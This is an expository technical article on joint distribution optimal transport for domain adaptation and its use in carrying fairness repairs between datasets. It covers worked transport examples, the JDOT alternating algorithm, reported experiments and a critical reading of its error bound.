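# Joint distribution alignment in domain adaptation, and its use in carrying fairness corrections from one dataset to another

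## The two problems and the tool they share

Domain adaptation is the part of machine learning that deals with predictors built in one setting and used in another. A developer has examples with known answers from the first setting and needs predictions in the second, where nobody has recorded the answers. *Joint distribution optimal transportation for domain adaptation* (Courty, Habrard and colleagues, 2017) proposed joint distribution optimal transport, or JDOT, which matches inputs and answers together instead of inputs alone. JDOT uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. Researchers in algorithmic fairness also use optimal transport to change the values in a dataset so that they depend less on a characteristic such as sex or race.

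The usual example of domain adaptation comes from computer vision. Someone has a collection of labelled photographs, called the source domain, and wants to predict labels for a newer, unlabelled collection, called the target domain. Courty and colleagues point out that even when both collections show the same kinds of object, the images may have been produced differently, with different cameras, lighting or file compression. A classifier trained on the source photographs can then fail on the target ones.

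The fairness example comes from *Optimal Transport for Fairness* (Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten, 2024). An employer holds many job applications. Every applicant supplied their career achievements and highest level of education, and a few also volunteered their religion and gender identity in a staff survey. Religion and gender identity are protected attributes ($S$), characteristics that should not influence a decision. Education is an unprotected attribute ($U$), a recorded characteristic that it makes sense to hold fixed when comparing groups. The few applications with $S$ are the research data, and the rest are the archive.

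Leaving the protected attribute out of the data does not make the data fair, because other features can act as proxies for it. Langbridge and colleagues give the example of *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 United States Supreme Court case. The company did not consider race directly, but it relied on high-school attendance and on tests set at the level of the median high-school graduate, and white candidates were almost ten times as likely as black candidates to be considered for promotion. A repair changes the feature values so that, among people with the same $U$, they depend less on $S$. To design a repair, the analyst needs some records that contain both the features and $S$, and only the research data have such records.

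Langbridge and colleagues cite JDOT as the inspiration for learning a repair on one dataset and applying it to another. Their repair transfers a rule for changing feature values instead of the labels that JDOT transfers.

### How two datasets can differ

Let $X$ stand for the input (a photograph, an application) and $Y$ for its label. The joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ gives the frequency of every combination of input and label. The marginal distributions $P(X)$ and $P(Y)$ give the frequency of inputs alone and of labels alone. A conditional distribution fixes one of the two: $P(Y\mid X)$ is how labels are distributed among cases with a given input, and $P(X\mid Y)$ is how inputs are distributed within a given class. The joint distribution factors either way,

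$$P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)=P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y).$$

In domain adaptation, the analyst can estimate the joint distribution $P_s(X,Y)$ of the source but only the marginal distribution $P_t(X)$ of the target.

Each factor can change while its partner stays the same, and the standard types of distribution shift correspond to these cases. Under covariate shift, the input distribution changes, $P_s(X)\neq P_t(X)$, while $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. An example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) is a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. Under label shift, class frequencies change, $P_s(Y)\neq P_t(Y)$, while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Under concept shift, $P(Y\mid X)$ changes while the input distribution stays the same. According to *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025),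 this can occur when classes are relative to some frame of reference. For example, the same flat may be labelled "expensive" in one city but not in another.

Covariate shift and label shift are easy to confuse, and an invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a source dataset has a thousand photographs, each of a cat or a dog, and the only feature is whether the background is indoors or outdoors. The target dataset has a thousand photographs without labels, and 320 of them have an indoor background, compared with 500 in the source.

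| Photographs per 1,000 | Source | Target under label shift | Target under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, indoors | 400 | 160 | 256 |
| Dog, indoors | 100 | 160 | 64 |
| Cat, outdoors | 100 | 40 | 136 |
| Dog, outdoors | 400 | 640 | 544 |
| All indoors | 500 | 320 | 320 |
| All cats | 500 | 200 | 392 |

Under label shift, four in five cats and one in five dogs are still indoors, so an indoor share of 32 per cent means that 20 per cent of the animals are cats. Under covariate shift, four in five indoor animals and one in five outdoor animals are still cats, so the same indoor share means that 39 per cent of the animals are cats. The unlabelled photographs are identical in both cases, so they cannot be used to tell which shift has occurred. Concept shift is worse in this respect, because the target inputs would match the source inputs exactly and the unlabelled data would show no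 change.

Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, states the general point: without some assumption about the shift, meaningful prediction of the target labels, or even of how common each label is, is not feasible. He attributes the popularity of the covariate-shift and label-shift assumptions to their intuitive appeal and easy computation, and notes that critics find either one alone insufficient for common tasks. The wider family he studies allows both at once. In a factorizable joint shift the ratio of target to source probability splits into a factor for the input and a factor for the label,

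$$\frac{P_t(x,y)}{P_s(x,y)}=h(x)\,g(y).$$

Setting $h=1$ gives label shift and setting $g=1$ gives covariate shift, and any shift of this form is equivalent to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. Because the assumption is more general than either special case, it does not determine a unique pair of factors when the analyst sees only the target inputs, so further constraints are needed.

A common correction for covariate shift weights each source example by how much more often its input occurs in the target than in the source. Weighting cannot account for target inputs that never occur in the source, so the method assumes that whatever can occur in the target can also occur in the source. Tasche calls this assumption rather strong. Optimal transport does not need the assumption because it compares distributions by the distances between their points, which still makes sense when the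 distributions have no points in common.

### Moving mass at the least cost

In this example, two small datasets consist of single numbers. In the source, 60 per cent of the records are 0 and 40 per cent are 2. In the target, half are 1 and half are 3. The percentages can be treated as mass at points on a line, where the cost of moving one unit of mass is the squared distance it travels.

| Cost per unit of mass | To target value 1 (mass 0.5) | To target value 3 (mass 0.5) |
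|---|---|---|
| From source value 0 (mass 0.6) | 1 | 9 |
| From source value 2 (mass 0.4) | 1 | 1 |

In the eighteenth century, Gaspard Monge posed the problem as a search for a map. A Monge map $T$ sends all the mass at each source point to one destination, so that the arriving mass reproduces the target distribution, and the best map has the smallest total cost. No such map exists for these datasets. The 0.6 at value 0 must move together, so the two target points can receive 0.6 and 0.4 in either order, or 1 and 0, but never 0.5 each. Whatever the percentages, one source point can never cover two target points. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, adds that this makes Monge's formulation asymmetric, since a map can merge two points into one but cannot split one into two.

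Leonid Kantorovich, who came to transport from economic planning, removed the difficulty by letting mass split. A coupling, or transport plan, is a table $\gamma$ whose entry $\gamma_{ij}$ is the mass that moves from source point $i$ to target point $j$. No entry may be negative, each row must add up to the source mass $a_i$, and each column must add up to the target mass $b_j$. Kantorovich's problem is to find, among all such tables, the one with the lowest total cost:

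$$\min_{\gamma}\ \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,\gamma_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j\gamma_{ij}=a_i,\quad \sum_i\gamma_{ij}=b_j .$$

A valid table always exists, because we can split the mass at each source point among all the target points in proportion to their masses, $\gamma_{ij}=a_ib_j$. Monge's problem is the special case in which each row of the table must have exactly one non-zero entry.

In the small example the row and column totals leave one number free. Once $m$ units go from 0 to 1, the rest follows:

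$$\gamma=\begin{pmatrix} m & 0.6-m\\ 0.5-m & m-0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad 0.1\le m\le 0.5 .$$

Multiplying each entry by its cost and adding gives a total of $5.8-8m$. The proportional table has $m=0.3$ and a total cost of 3.4. The lowest-cost table has $m=0.5$ and a total cost of 1.8. It moves 0.5 from value 0 to value 1, the remaining 0.1 from value 0 to value 3, and all 0.4 from value 2 to value 3.

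For numbers on a line, we can find this answer more quickly by sorting both sets of points, then filling the targets from left to right with mass from the sources, also taken from left to right. Peyré proves that this method is optimal whenever the cost is a convex function of the difference between the two values, as the squared distance is. He also shows that some optimal coupling between $n$ and $k$ points has at most $n+k-1$ non-zero entries, here three out of four, so splitting is the exception even when it is allowed. When both datasets have the same number of points with equal weights, an optimal coupling can pair them one to one, so the Monge and Kantorovich problems have the same minimum cost.

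The lowest cost doubles as a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. If the cost is a distance $d$ raised to a power $p\ge 1$, then

$$W_p=\Big(\min_\gamma \sum_{i,j} d(x_i,y_j)^p\,\gamma_{ij}\Big)^{1/p}$$

is the $p$-Wasserstein distance. In the example $p=2$ and $W_2=\sqrt{1.8}$, about 1.34. It behaves as a distance should: it is the same in both directions, it is zero only when the distributions coincide, and a detour through a third distribution never shortens it. Its size depends on the units of the underlying distance, so recording ages in months instead of years makes it twelve times larger. *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport* (2026) puts the name down to the vagaries of misattribution, since it was Kantorovich who used transport to define a distance between distributions.

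Exact solvers become slow when both datasets are large. A common remedy is entropic regularisation, which adds to the total cost a term that rewards spreading the mass out:

$$\min_\gamma\ \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,\gamma_{ij}+\varepsilon\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\log\gamma_{ij}.$$

The positive number $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the reward. The solution always has the form $\gamma_{ij}=u_i\,e^{-C_{ij}/\varepsilon}\,v_j$, and the Sinkhorn algorithm finds the multipliers $u_i$ and $v_j$. It starts from the table $e^{-C_{ij}/\varepsilon}$ and scales each row to its correct total. It then scales each column to its correct total, which changes the row totals, so it repeats both steps until all the totals are correct to within a tolerance. With $\varepsilon=4$ in the example, the first row scaling leaves column totals of 0.73 and 0.27 instead of 0.5 each. The column scaling then leaves row totals of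 0.49 and 0.51 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, and further rounds reduce these errors.

The result, however, solves a slightly different problem. For $\varepsilon=4$, Sinkhorn's algorithm converges to a table with 0.41 and 0.19 in the top row and 0.09 and 0.31 in the bottom row. Its transport cost is 2.52, compared with the true minimum of 1.8. A smaller $\varepsilon$ brings the table closer to the minimum-cost coupling, and with $\varepsilon=1$ the two are almost indistinguishable. As $\varepsilon$ becomes very large, the costs stop affecting the result and the table approaches the proportional one.

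A coupling gives more than a distance, because it also records which points correspond, and that is what makes it useful when labels are missing. Peyré describes the simplest way to carry labels over: give each target point the average of the source labels that reach it, weighted by mass,

$$\tilde y_j=\frac{1}{b_j}\sum_i \gamma_{ij}\,y_i .$$

If the source records at 0 are cats and those at 2 are dogs, the target records at 1 receive mass only from cats under the lowest-cost coupling. Those at 3 receive 0.1 from cats and 0.4 from dogs, so the rule labels them one-fifth cat and four-fifths dog. The cost depends only on positions, so a pair has a low cost whenever its inputs are close together, whatever the target record's true label. JDOT also includes the labels in the cost.

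## Matching inputs and labels together: the JDOT procedure

JDOT grew out of a simpler recipe that transports the inputs alone. Courty, Flamary and Tuia (2014), in *Domain adaptation with regularized optimal transport*, proposed moving the source examples onto the target domain and then training any standard classifier on the moved examples. Courty, Flamary and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Transport for Domain Adaptation*, set the recipe out in three steps:

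1. Treat the source inputs and the target inputs as two distributions of mass.
2. Find the cheapest coupling between them, with squared distance as the cost.
3. Move each source input to where its mass goes, keep its label, and train a classifier on the moved examples.

A source point whose mass splits has several destinations, so step 3 uses their average, weighted by mass. This is the barycentric mapping:

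$$\hat x_i=\frac{1}{a_i}\sum_j\gamma_{ij}\,x^t_j .$$

In the earlier example with source values 0 and 2, the optimal coupling splits the mass at 0 between the target values 1 and 3. The records at 0 therefore move to the weighted average $(0.5\times1+0.1\times3)/0.6$, about 1.33, where there are no target records.

The recipe assumes that some unknown transformation $T$ has changed the inputs but not their labels, so that $P_s(y\mid x)=P_t(y\mid T(x))$. For example, a cat photographed with a different camera is still a cat. The optimal coupling must also recover the true transformation, which is not guaranteed in general. Courty and colleagues proved exact recovery when the two datasets have equally many points with equal weights, no two source points coincide, and each target point equals $Ax+b$ for some source point $x$, where $A$ is a symmetric positive definite matrix. Shifts and stretches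 along perpendicular axes satisfy the last condition, but rotations do not.

Their test on rotated data shows how the method degrades outside that family. The source had two classes shaped like interlocking crescent moons, with 150 points each, and the target was the same shape, rotated. The table gives the error rate on 1,000 new target points, averaged over ten runs.

| Rotation of the target | 20° | 40° | 50° | 90° |
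|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 10.4% | 31.2% | 40.0% | 82.8% |
| Transport of inputs alone | 2.8% | 10.9% | 20.6% | 50.7% |
| Transport with a class penalty | 0% | 1.3% | 19.6% | 50.8% |

At 90°, the error is the same as for guessing. Courty and colleagues point out that rotating the moons the other way and swapping their labels would have produced similar target inputs, so one cannot tell from unlabelled data which change took place.

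While the coupling is being computed, the class penalty in the last row uses the source labels to raise the cost of any coupling in which a single target point receives mass from several classes. The penalty makes sense only if each class is about as common in the target domain as in the source, although the same researchers report that small deviations do little harm.

### The joint cost

In the 2017 paper, Courty and colleagues objected that there was no clear reason for the transformation to preserve the conditional distribution. They also saw moving the points as an indirect way to obtain a target predictor, and the barycentric mapping only approximately reproduces the target distribution. JDOT learns the predictor directly, without moving points.

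If the target labels were known, one could compare whole examples. The cost of matching a source example $(x_i^s,y_i)$ with a target example $(x_j^t,y_j^t)$ would be

$$\alpha\,d(x_i^s,x_j^t)+L(y_i,y_j^t),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the inputs, $L$ is a loss that measures how far the labels disagree, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets how much distance counts. A match is cheap when the inputs are close and the labels agree.

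Because the target labels are missing, JDOT puts the predictor's own output $f(x_j^t)$ in their place. The coupling and the predictor are then both unknown, and JDOT looks for the pair that gives the lowest total:

$$\min_{f,\,\gamma}\ \sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\Big(\alpha\,d(x_i^s,x_j^t)+L\big(y_i,f(x_j^t)\big)\Big)+\lambda\,\Omega(f).$$

Every source point has mass $1/n_s$ and every target point $1/n_t$, where $n_s$ and $n_t$ are the dataset sizes. The last term penalizes complicated predictors, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without this term, the minimum over $\gamma$ is a Wasserstein distance between the joint distribution of the source and the joint distribution that $f$ implies for the target. Courty and colleagues also proved that this distance is part of an upper bound on the predictor's target error, under conditions on how labels vary with inputs.

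JDOT trains the predictor only on target inputs, using the source labels that the coupling matches to them. When $\alpha$ is very large, the distance between source and target inputs determines the coupling, so JDOT uses the same coupling as the earlier recipe.

### Alternating between the coupling and the predictor

Finding both unknowns at once is hard, but each is a standard problem when the other is fixed. The algorithm therefore alternates:

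1. Start with some predictor $f$, for instance one trained on the source.
2. Fill in the cost table $C_{ij}=\alpha\,d(x_i^s,x_j^t)+L(y_i,f(x_j^t))$.
3. Solve the optimal transport problem for this table, which gives the coupling $\gamma$.
4. Hold $\gamma$ fixed and refit $f$ by minimising $\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}L(y_i,f(x_j^t))+\lambda\,\Omega(f)$.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the results settle.

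The distances stay the same, so only the label part of the table needs recomputing. Step 3 can use any transport solver, including Sinkhorn's algorithm. *DeepJDOT (2018)* applies the same alternation to neural networks by working on small batches.

Step 4 looks expensive, because it has one term for every pair of a source and a target point. For squared loss most of that work disappears. Let

$$\hat y_j=n_t\sum_i\gamma_{ij}\,y_i$$

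be the average source label that reaches target point $j$, weighted by mass. Expanding the square gives

$$\sum_i\gamma_{ij}\big(y_i-f(x_j^t)\big)^2=\frac{1}{n_t}\big(\hat y_j-f(x_j^t)\big)^2+\sum_i\gamma_{ij}\,(y_i-\hat y_j)^2 .$$

The last sum does not involve $f$, so it cannot affect the refit. The refit is therefore ordinary regression from the target inputs to the averaged labels $\hat y_j$. With 2,000 points in each domain, it has 2,000 terms instead of four million.

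Classification with a hinge loss, the loss used in support vector machines, simplifies in a similar way. For each class, the analyst computes the share of a target point's mass that comes from source points in that class. If a target point receives four-fifths of its mass from dogs, the dog-versus-rest classifier treats it as a dog with weight 0.8 and as something else with weight 0.2. In both versions, the correct formula sums over the source points and multiplies by $n_t$, as above. Of the two formulas printed in the 2017 paper, one has a wrong index and the other a wrong factor.

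Steps 3 and 4 each minimise the same objective over one unknown, so the objective never rises. Courty and colleagues use a known result on alternating minimisation to show that any limit point of the sequence of couplings and predictors is a critical point of the objective. At a critical point, no small change to the coupling or the predictor lowers the objective to first order. A critical point need not be a global minimum, and the result does not concern accuracy on the target.

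Accuracy can fall while the objective improves. On one image task, with photographs from a professional camera as the source and Amazon product pictures as the target, accuracy rose from 80.9 per cent to 88.1 per cent by the sixth round, then slipped and settled at 87.8 per cent. On the three tasks for which the paper gives round-by-round figures, the results had roughly settled after about ten rounds.

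### Four points by hand

Suppose a sensor produces one number per record. The source has a record at 0 in class 0 and a record at 2 in class 1. The sensor then drifts upwards by 1.5, so the target records are at 1.5 and 3.5, with true classes 0 and 1. A classifier trained on the source, with its threshold at 1, puts both target records in class 1.

Each record has half the mass. For simplicity, the distance is the absolute difference between two values, and the label loss is the squared difference between two labels, which is 1 if they disagree and 0 if they agree. The records can be paired in two ways. The straight pairing matches 0 with 1.5 and 2 with 3.5. Both distances are 1.5, so the distance term is $1.5\alpha$. The crossed pairing matches 0 with 3.5 and 2 with 1.5, so its distance term is $\tfrac12(3.5+0.5)\alpha=2\alpha$.

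| Current labels at 1.5 and 3.5 | Total cost, straight pairing | Total cost, crossed pairing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (source classifier) | $1.5\alpha+0.5$ | $2\alpha+0.5$ |
| 0 and 1 (correct) | $1.5\alpha$ | $2\alpha+1$ |
| 1 and 0 (reversed) | $1.5\alpha+1$ | $2\alpha$ |

With the source classifier as the starting point, the label part is the same for both pairings, because the source record in class 0 has a different label from the one predicted for either target record. The distance part therefore decides between them, and the straight pairing has the lower total for any positive $\alpha$. The refit then gives the record at 1.5 the label 0 and the record at 3.5 the label 1. In the next round the straight pairing has an even lower total, so nothing changes, and the algorithm has found the correct labels after one refit.

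Now suppose the starting predictor has the labels reversed. The crossed pairing is optimal when $2\alpha<1.5\alpha+1$, or $\alpha<2$. Its transported labels are again 1 and 0, so the refit returns the same predictor and the algorithm stops at once with both labels wrong.

Partial pairings show why the algorithm cannot escape. Let $s$ be the share of mass that follows the straight pairing. After the refit with squared loss, the objective is

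$$2\alpha-0.5\alpha\,s+s(1-s).$$

With $\alpha=2/7$ the objective is 0.57 at the reversed labels ($s=0$) and 0.43 at the correct ones ($s=1$), but it rises to 0.76 in between. Each step can only lower the objective, so the algorithm stays at the reversed labels if it starts there. They are a critical point of the kind that the convergence result allows. When $\alpha$ is above 2, the initial rise disappears and the algorithm reaches the straight pairing from any starting point.

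Transporting the inputs alone would also have found the correct labels in this example, since the straight pairing has the smaller total distance. More generally, suppose that both datasets have the same number of equally weighted points and that the predictor can give any label to any target point without penalty. If each target point gets the label of its partner in the input pairing with the smallest total distance, the label loss is zero and the distance term is at its minimum, so no other solution of the JDOT objective does better.

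The label term can therefore improve on that solution only when something restricts the predictor or forces mass from different classes to mix. A linear classifier, for example, cannot reproduce labels scattered at random across the target, so a pairing that scatters them incurs label loss. A pairing that moves mass slightly farther but puts the two classes on either side of a line can then achieve a lower total objective. This effect is weaker with a flexible predictor, though the penalty $\lambda\,\Omega(f)$ partly restores it. Even when the two objectives have the same minimizer, the label term affects which solution the algorithm reaches, as the reversed start showed.

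### Choosing the weight on distance

The number $\alpha$ converts distance into units of label loss. It has to change if the inputs change units, and there is no universal good value. Courty and colleagues suggest

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{\max_{i,j}d(x_i^s,x_j^t)},$$

which makes the most distant pair cost exactly 1, comparable to one full disagreement between labels. The rule needs no target labels and adjusts itself to the units. It also depends on a single pair of records. If a faulty sensor reading puts one target record a hundred times further away than the rest, $\alpha$ shrinks about a hundredfold and the distances between all the other records almost stop counting.

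In the four-point example the largest distance is 3.5, so the rule gives $\alpha=2/7$, about 0.29. That is enough when the algorithm starts from the source classifier, but far below the 2 needed to undo a reversed start.

The 2017 paper tests several values of $\alpha$ on a toy problem with three classes of points in the plane and a target made by rotating the source 45 degrees. Accuracy was best at 0.5, 1 and 10. It was worse at 0.1, where the label cost dominated. At 50 and 100 the distance dominated, which makes the method equivalent to the earlier recipe, and the gain over no adaptation was smaller, so the label term did help on this problem.

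The alternative to the rule is cross-validation, which normally means trying several values and keeping the one that predicts best on held-out labelled data. The target has no labels, so Courty and colleagues used a reverse form for their image experiment. *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar method called circular validation. In this method, the analyst adapts from source to target and predicts the target labels, then treats those predictions as true and adapts back from target to source. The score is the share of source labels predicted correctly on the way back.

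This check would expose the reversed labels in the four-point example. With class 1 at 1.5 and class 0 at 3.5, a classifier trained on the target puts both source records in class 1, so the pairing again depends only on distance, which favors the straight one. The record at 0 then gets class 1 and the record at 2 gets class 0, both of which are wrong. The correct target labels would have recovered both source labels.

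Some users weight the distance and the label loss separately, as *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy (2026)* does. For an exact coupling, only the ratio of the two weights matters, so this adds no freedom to step 3.

### The 2017 experiments

Courty and colleagues tested JDOT on images, product reviews and indoor positioning. The image test, Caltech-Office, has four collections of photographs of the same kinds of object: Amazon product pictures, a general collection called Caltech-256, webcam images and images from a high-resolution camera. Pairing each collection as source with each of the others as target gives twelve tasks. All methods used a linear classifier on features from a neural network already trained on other images.

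| Method | Mean accuracy over twelve tasks | p-value against JDOT |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 83.92% | below 0.01 |
| Transport of inputs, entropic regularisation | 86.02% | 0.25 |
| Transport of inputs, class penalty | 86.95% | 0.86 |
| JDOT | 89.04% | – |

JDOT was more accurate than no adaptation in eleven of the twelve tasks. The exception was adapting from Caltech-256 to Amazon pictures, where it scored 91.54 per cent, against 92.07 without adaptation. The paper nevertheless describes the adaptation as successful in every case. The five-point average gain is clear enough, but the p-values are not good evidence that JDOT beats the earlier transport methods.

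JDOT's mean accuracy was two points higher than that of transport with the class penalty, but the p-value was 0.86 because the lead came from three tasks, where JDOT gained 13.4, 9.8 and 8.3 points. On the other nine it was slightly behind overall, and across all twelve it won five, lost six and tied one. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the ranks of the differences, so the three large gains affect it less than they affect the mean. On this dataset, matching labels as well as inputs made a large difference in a few cases and little difference in most.

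The second test used a small neural network to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews. The network learned from reviews of one product type (books, DVDs, electronics or kitchen goods) and classified reviews of another. One baseline was a domain-adversarial network, which learns features that a second network cannot use to tell the two domains apart. JDOT with hinge loss averaged 78.7 per cent accuracy, against 76.3 per cent for the adversarial network and 75.9 per cent for a network with no adaptation.

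The paper reports that JDOT beat the adversarial network on eleven of twelve tasks, but its table shows ten, because the adversarial network was also ahead by a tenth of a point when adapting from kitchen goods to electronics. On both tasks JDOT lost, the network with no adaptation also beat JDOT. The average gain of about three points is more convincing because JDOT set $\alpha$ by the one-over-largest-distance rule, without tuning, and ran for ten rounds.

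The third test was a regression problem, predicting a device's position in a hallway from the strength of several Wifi signals it records. When the source and target came from different time periods, a prediction counted as correct if it fell within three metres of the true position. JDOT came first on one of three tasks, with 93.0 per cent, and other methods beat it on the other two. When the source and target came from different devices, the margin was six metres, and JDOT scored 98.8, 98.5 and 99.3 per cent, at least ten points ahead of the best competitor each time.

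The device results are the strongest in the paper. The competing methods had the advantage of being tuned on a small labelled part of the target, while JDOT again used the rule for $\alpha$. Courty and colleagues suggest that optimal transport can handle large input shifts that methods based on weighting or other divergence measures cannot.

These experiments compared JDOT with the methods of its time, on data that its developers chose. Lalou and colleagues later compared some twenty methods on eight real datasets, choosing the settings without target labels. JDOT's average rank was 11.42, slightly worse than the 10.66 of a classifier with no adaptation.

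### Using the coupling without moving points

Some newer work still maps points. *Geometric Domain Adaptation via Optimal Transport for Linear Regression in R^2 (2026)* shows that optimal transport recovers certain transformations exactly for datasets of equal size, and uses the recovered transformation to adapt a regression line when the target has very few labels. Other methods use the coupling without a map, as JDOT does, but in a different way.

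Sad Saoud, Ngolè Mboula and Slimani (2026), in *Beyond Mapping*, treat the coupling as a graph. Every source point and every target point is a node, and the mass $\gamma_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between source point $i$ and target point $j$. They form the matrix

$$\mathcal A=\begin{pmatrix}0&\gamma\\ \gamma^{\top}&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathcal L=I-D^{-1/2}\mathcal A D^{-1/2},$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each node's total link strength. The eigenvectors of $\mathcal L$ with the smallest eigenvalues supply new coordinates for every node, a technique known as spectral embedding. Points with strong links, direct or through others, receive similar coordinates. The classifier then trains on the new coordinates of labelled points.

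In the four-point example, the straight pairing produces a graph with two separate pieces, {0, 1.5} and {2, 3.5}. Both points in each piece receive the same coordinates, so a classifier that learns the classes of 0 and 2 also labels 1.5 and 3.5 correctly. No point has to move to an average position such as 1.33, where there may be no data. With many points per class, an exact one-to-one coupling would split the graph into isolated pairs and lose the class structure, so the method uses entropic regularisation to spread mass within each cluster.

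On a test of finding faults in electrical cables from reflected signals, the embedding reached 62.1 per cent on average, against 37.3 per cent with no adaptation. All the competing transport methods did worse than no adaptation. On recognising music genres, the embedding reached 59.0 per cent, far behind the 82.1 per cent of a method that also used class labels when transporting the points. The researchers think that test is difficult because its ten classes lead to more matches between points of different classes. The embedding does not use labels to build the coupling, so any wrong matches in the coupling carry over to it.

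It also covers only the points present when the coupling was computed, whereas a JDOT predictor applies to any new input. *Learning Transferable Representations Across Distributional Shifts via Koopman Operator and Optimal Transport* (Sad Saoud, Ngolè Mboula and Gouy-Pailler, 2026) removes this limit by coupling Gaussian distributions instead of points. The links then extend over the whole input space, and the new coordinates are defined for points that arrive later.

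In their version of the cable test, which averaged scores over twelve pairs of domains, a classifier with no adaptation scored 37.4 per cent. Mapping points with a Sinkhorn coupling gave 33.1 per cent, and the neural version of JDOT gave 40.4 per cent. The new method reached 58.5 per cent on the target points used for adaptation and 64.7 per cent on held-out target points.

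## When joint alignment can be trusted

The JDOT objective contains no true target labels, so a falling objective does not show that the target predictions are improving. Courty and colleagues proved that the target error is at most the quantity that JDOT minimises plus other terms that depend on the missing labels.

### The bound and its terms

Let $\mathrm{err}_S(f)$ and $\mathrm{err}_T(f)$ be the average loss of a predictor $f$ on the source and target domains. For any positive number $\lambda$, with the weight on distance set to $\alpha=k\lambda$, the theorem gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the two datasets,

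$$\mathrm{err}_T(f)\le W_1(\hat P_s,\hat P_t^f)+\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{c'}\log\tfrac{2}{\delta}}\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{n_s}}+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{n_t}}\Big)+\mathrm{err}_S(f^*)+\mathrm{err}_T(f^*)+kM\phi(\lambda).$$

The Wasserstein distance $W_1(\hat P_s,\hat P_t^f)$ is the JDOT objective without its penalty on complex predictors, and anyone with the two datasets can compute it. The term with the square roots accounts for the difference between the samples and the populations they come from, and $c'$ is a constant that depends on those populations.

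The function $f^*$ is the best common predictor, the rule with the lowest total error over both domains. If its error is large, no single rule predicts well in both domains, and the bound is of little use.

The last term is a penalty for matched points that are close together but have different labels. Courty and colleagues call the underlying condition probabilistic transfer Lipschitzness. Draw a pair $(x_s,x_t)$ from the coupling $\Pi$, with probability equal to the mass it carries. The condition is that, for every $\lambda>0$,

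$$\Pr\big[\,|f^*(x_s)-f^*(x_t)|>\lambda\,d(x_s,x_t)\,\big]\le\phi(\lambda).$$

With labels 0 and 1, $\phi(\lambda)$ is an upper bound on the share of matched mass that pairs points of different classes less than $1/\lambda$ apart. $M$ is the largest difference between two labels under $f^*$, and $k$ is the most the loss can change per unit change in a label. A larger $\lambda$ reduces the penalty because fewer pairs count as close, but it also raises $\alpha$ and therefore the distance part of $W_1$.

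The paper overstates its result when it concludes that learning with JDOT is equivalent to minimising a bound on the target error. The coupling in the condition is the optimal one for the current $f$, so $\phi$ and $f^*$ can change whenever $f$ does. JDOT lowers one term of the bound but does not control the others.

### The main steps of the proof

1. By the triangle inequality, $L(y,f(x))\le L(y,f^*(x))+L(f^*(x),f(x))$ for every target example. Averaging shows that $\mathrm{err}_T(f)$ is at most $\mathrm{err}_T(f^*)$ plus the average disagreement between $f$ and $f^*$ on the target.
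2. That disagreement is the error $f^*$ would have if the predictions of $f$ were the true target labels. It is at most $\mathrm{err}_S(f^*)$ plus the gap between these two errors of $f^*$.
3. Both errors in the gap are averages of the same function, $L(y,f^*(x))$, over two different distributions. Under any coupling of the distributions, the gap is at most the average difference in that function between matched examples. The proof uses the coupling with the lowest JDOT cost.
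4. For one matched pair, the difference is at most $k\,|f^*(x_s)-f^*(x_t)|+L(y_s,f(x_t))$.
5. Probabilistic transfer Lipschitzness replaces $k\,|f^*(x_s)-f^*(x_t)|$ with $k\lambda\,d(x_s,x_t)$, except on a share $\phi(\lambda)$ of the mass, where it is at most $kM$. Since $\alpha=k\lambda$, the rest is exactly the JDOT cost.
6. The triangle inequality for $W_1$ replaces the two populations with the two samples, which adds the sampling term.

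The sampling term looks too optimistic. It relies on a result by Bolley and co-authors that limits the chance that a sample of size $n$ lies more than $\varepsilon$ from its population. That result holds only when $n$ is at least a constant times $\varepsilon^{-(d'+2)}$, where $d'$ is any number greater than the dimension of the data, counting inputs and labels. The theorem sets $\varepsilon$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, which violates this condition for large samples. The result supports only a term that shrinks like $n^{-1/(d'+2)}$. Halving that term takes more than 16 times as much data with one input feature and one label, and more than 8,000 times as much with ten features and one label.

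### The four points again

The earlier example had source records at 0 (class 0) and 2 (class 1) and target records at 1.5 and 3.5. Starting from the source classifier, JDOT pairs 0 with 1.5 and 2 with 3.5, and labels the target records 0 and 1. Treating the four records as the whole population removes the sampling term. With the absolute difference between labels as the loss, $k=M=1$ and $\alpha=\lambda$, so the objective is $1.5\lambda$.

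Suppose first that the true target labels are 0 and 1. A common predictor can be right on all four records, and the records in each matched pair have the same label, so the penalty is zero for every $\lambda$. The bound is then $1.5\lambda$, which we can make as small as we like by choosing a small $\lambda$.

Now suppose the true labels are 1 and 0. JDOT then misclassifies both target records. A common predictor can still classify all four records correctly by putting 1.5 and 2 in class 1 and the other two in class 0, but each matched pair consists of records from different classes, 1.5 apart. If $\lambda$ is below $2/3$, the penalty is 1. If $\lambda$ is at least $2/3$, the penalty is zero but $1.5\lambda$ is at least 1. The bound is therefore at least 1 for every $\lambda$.

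| | True labels 0 and 1 | True labels 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Objective at $\alpha=2/7$ | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Error of the best common predictor | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty at $\lambda=2/7$ | 0 | 1 |
| Bound at $\lambda=2/7$ | 0.43 | 1.43 |
| Lowest limit over all $\lambda$ | 0 | 1 |
| JDOT's true target error | 0 | 1 |

If predictors can only use a single threshold, the best common predictor gets one of the four records wrong. Half of the total moves from the penalty to the common predictor's error, and the lowest limit is still 1. The bound is correct in both columns, but every row that differs between them depends on the target labels.

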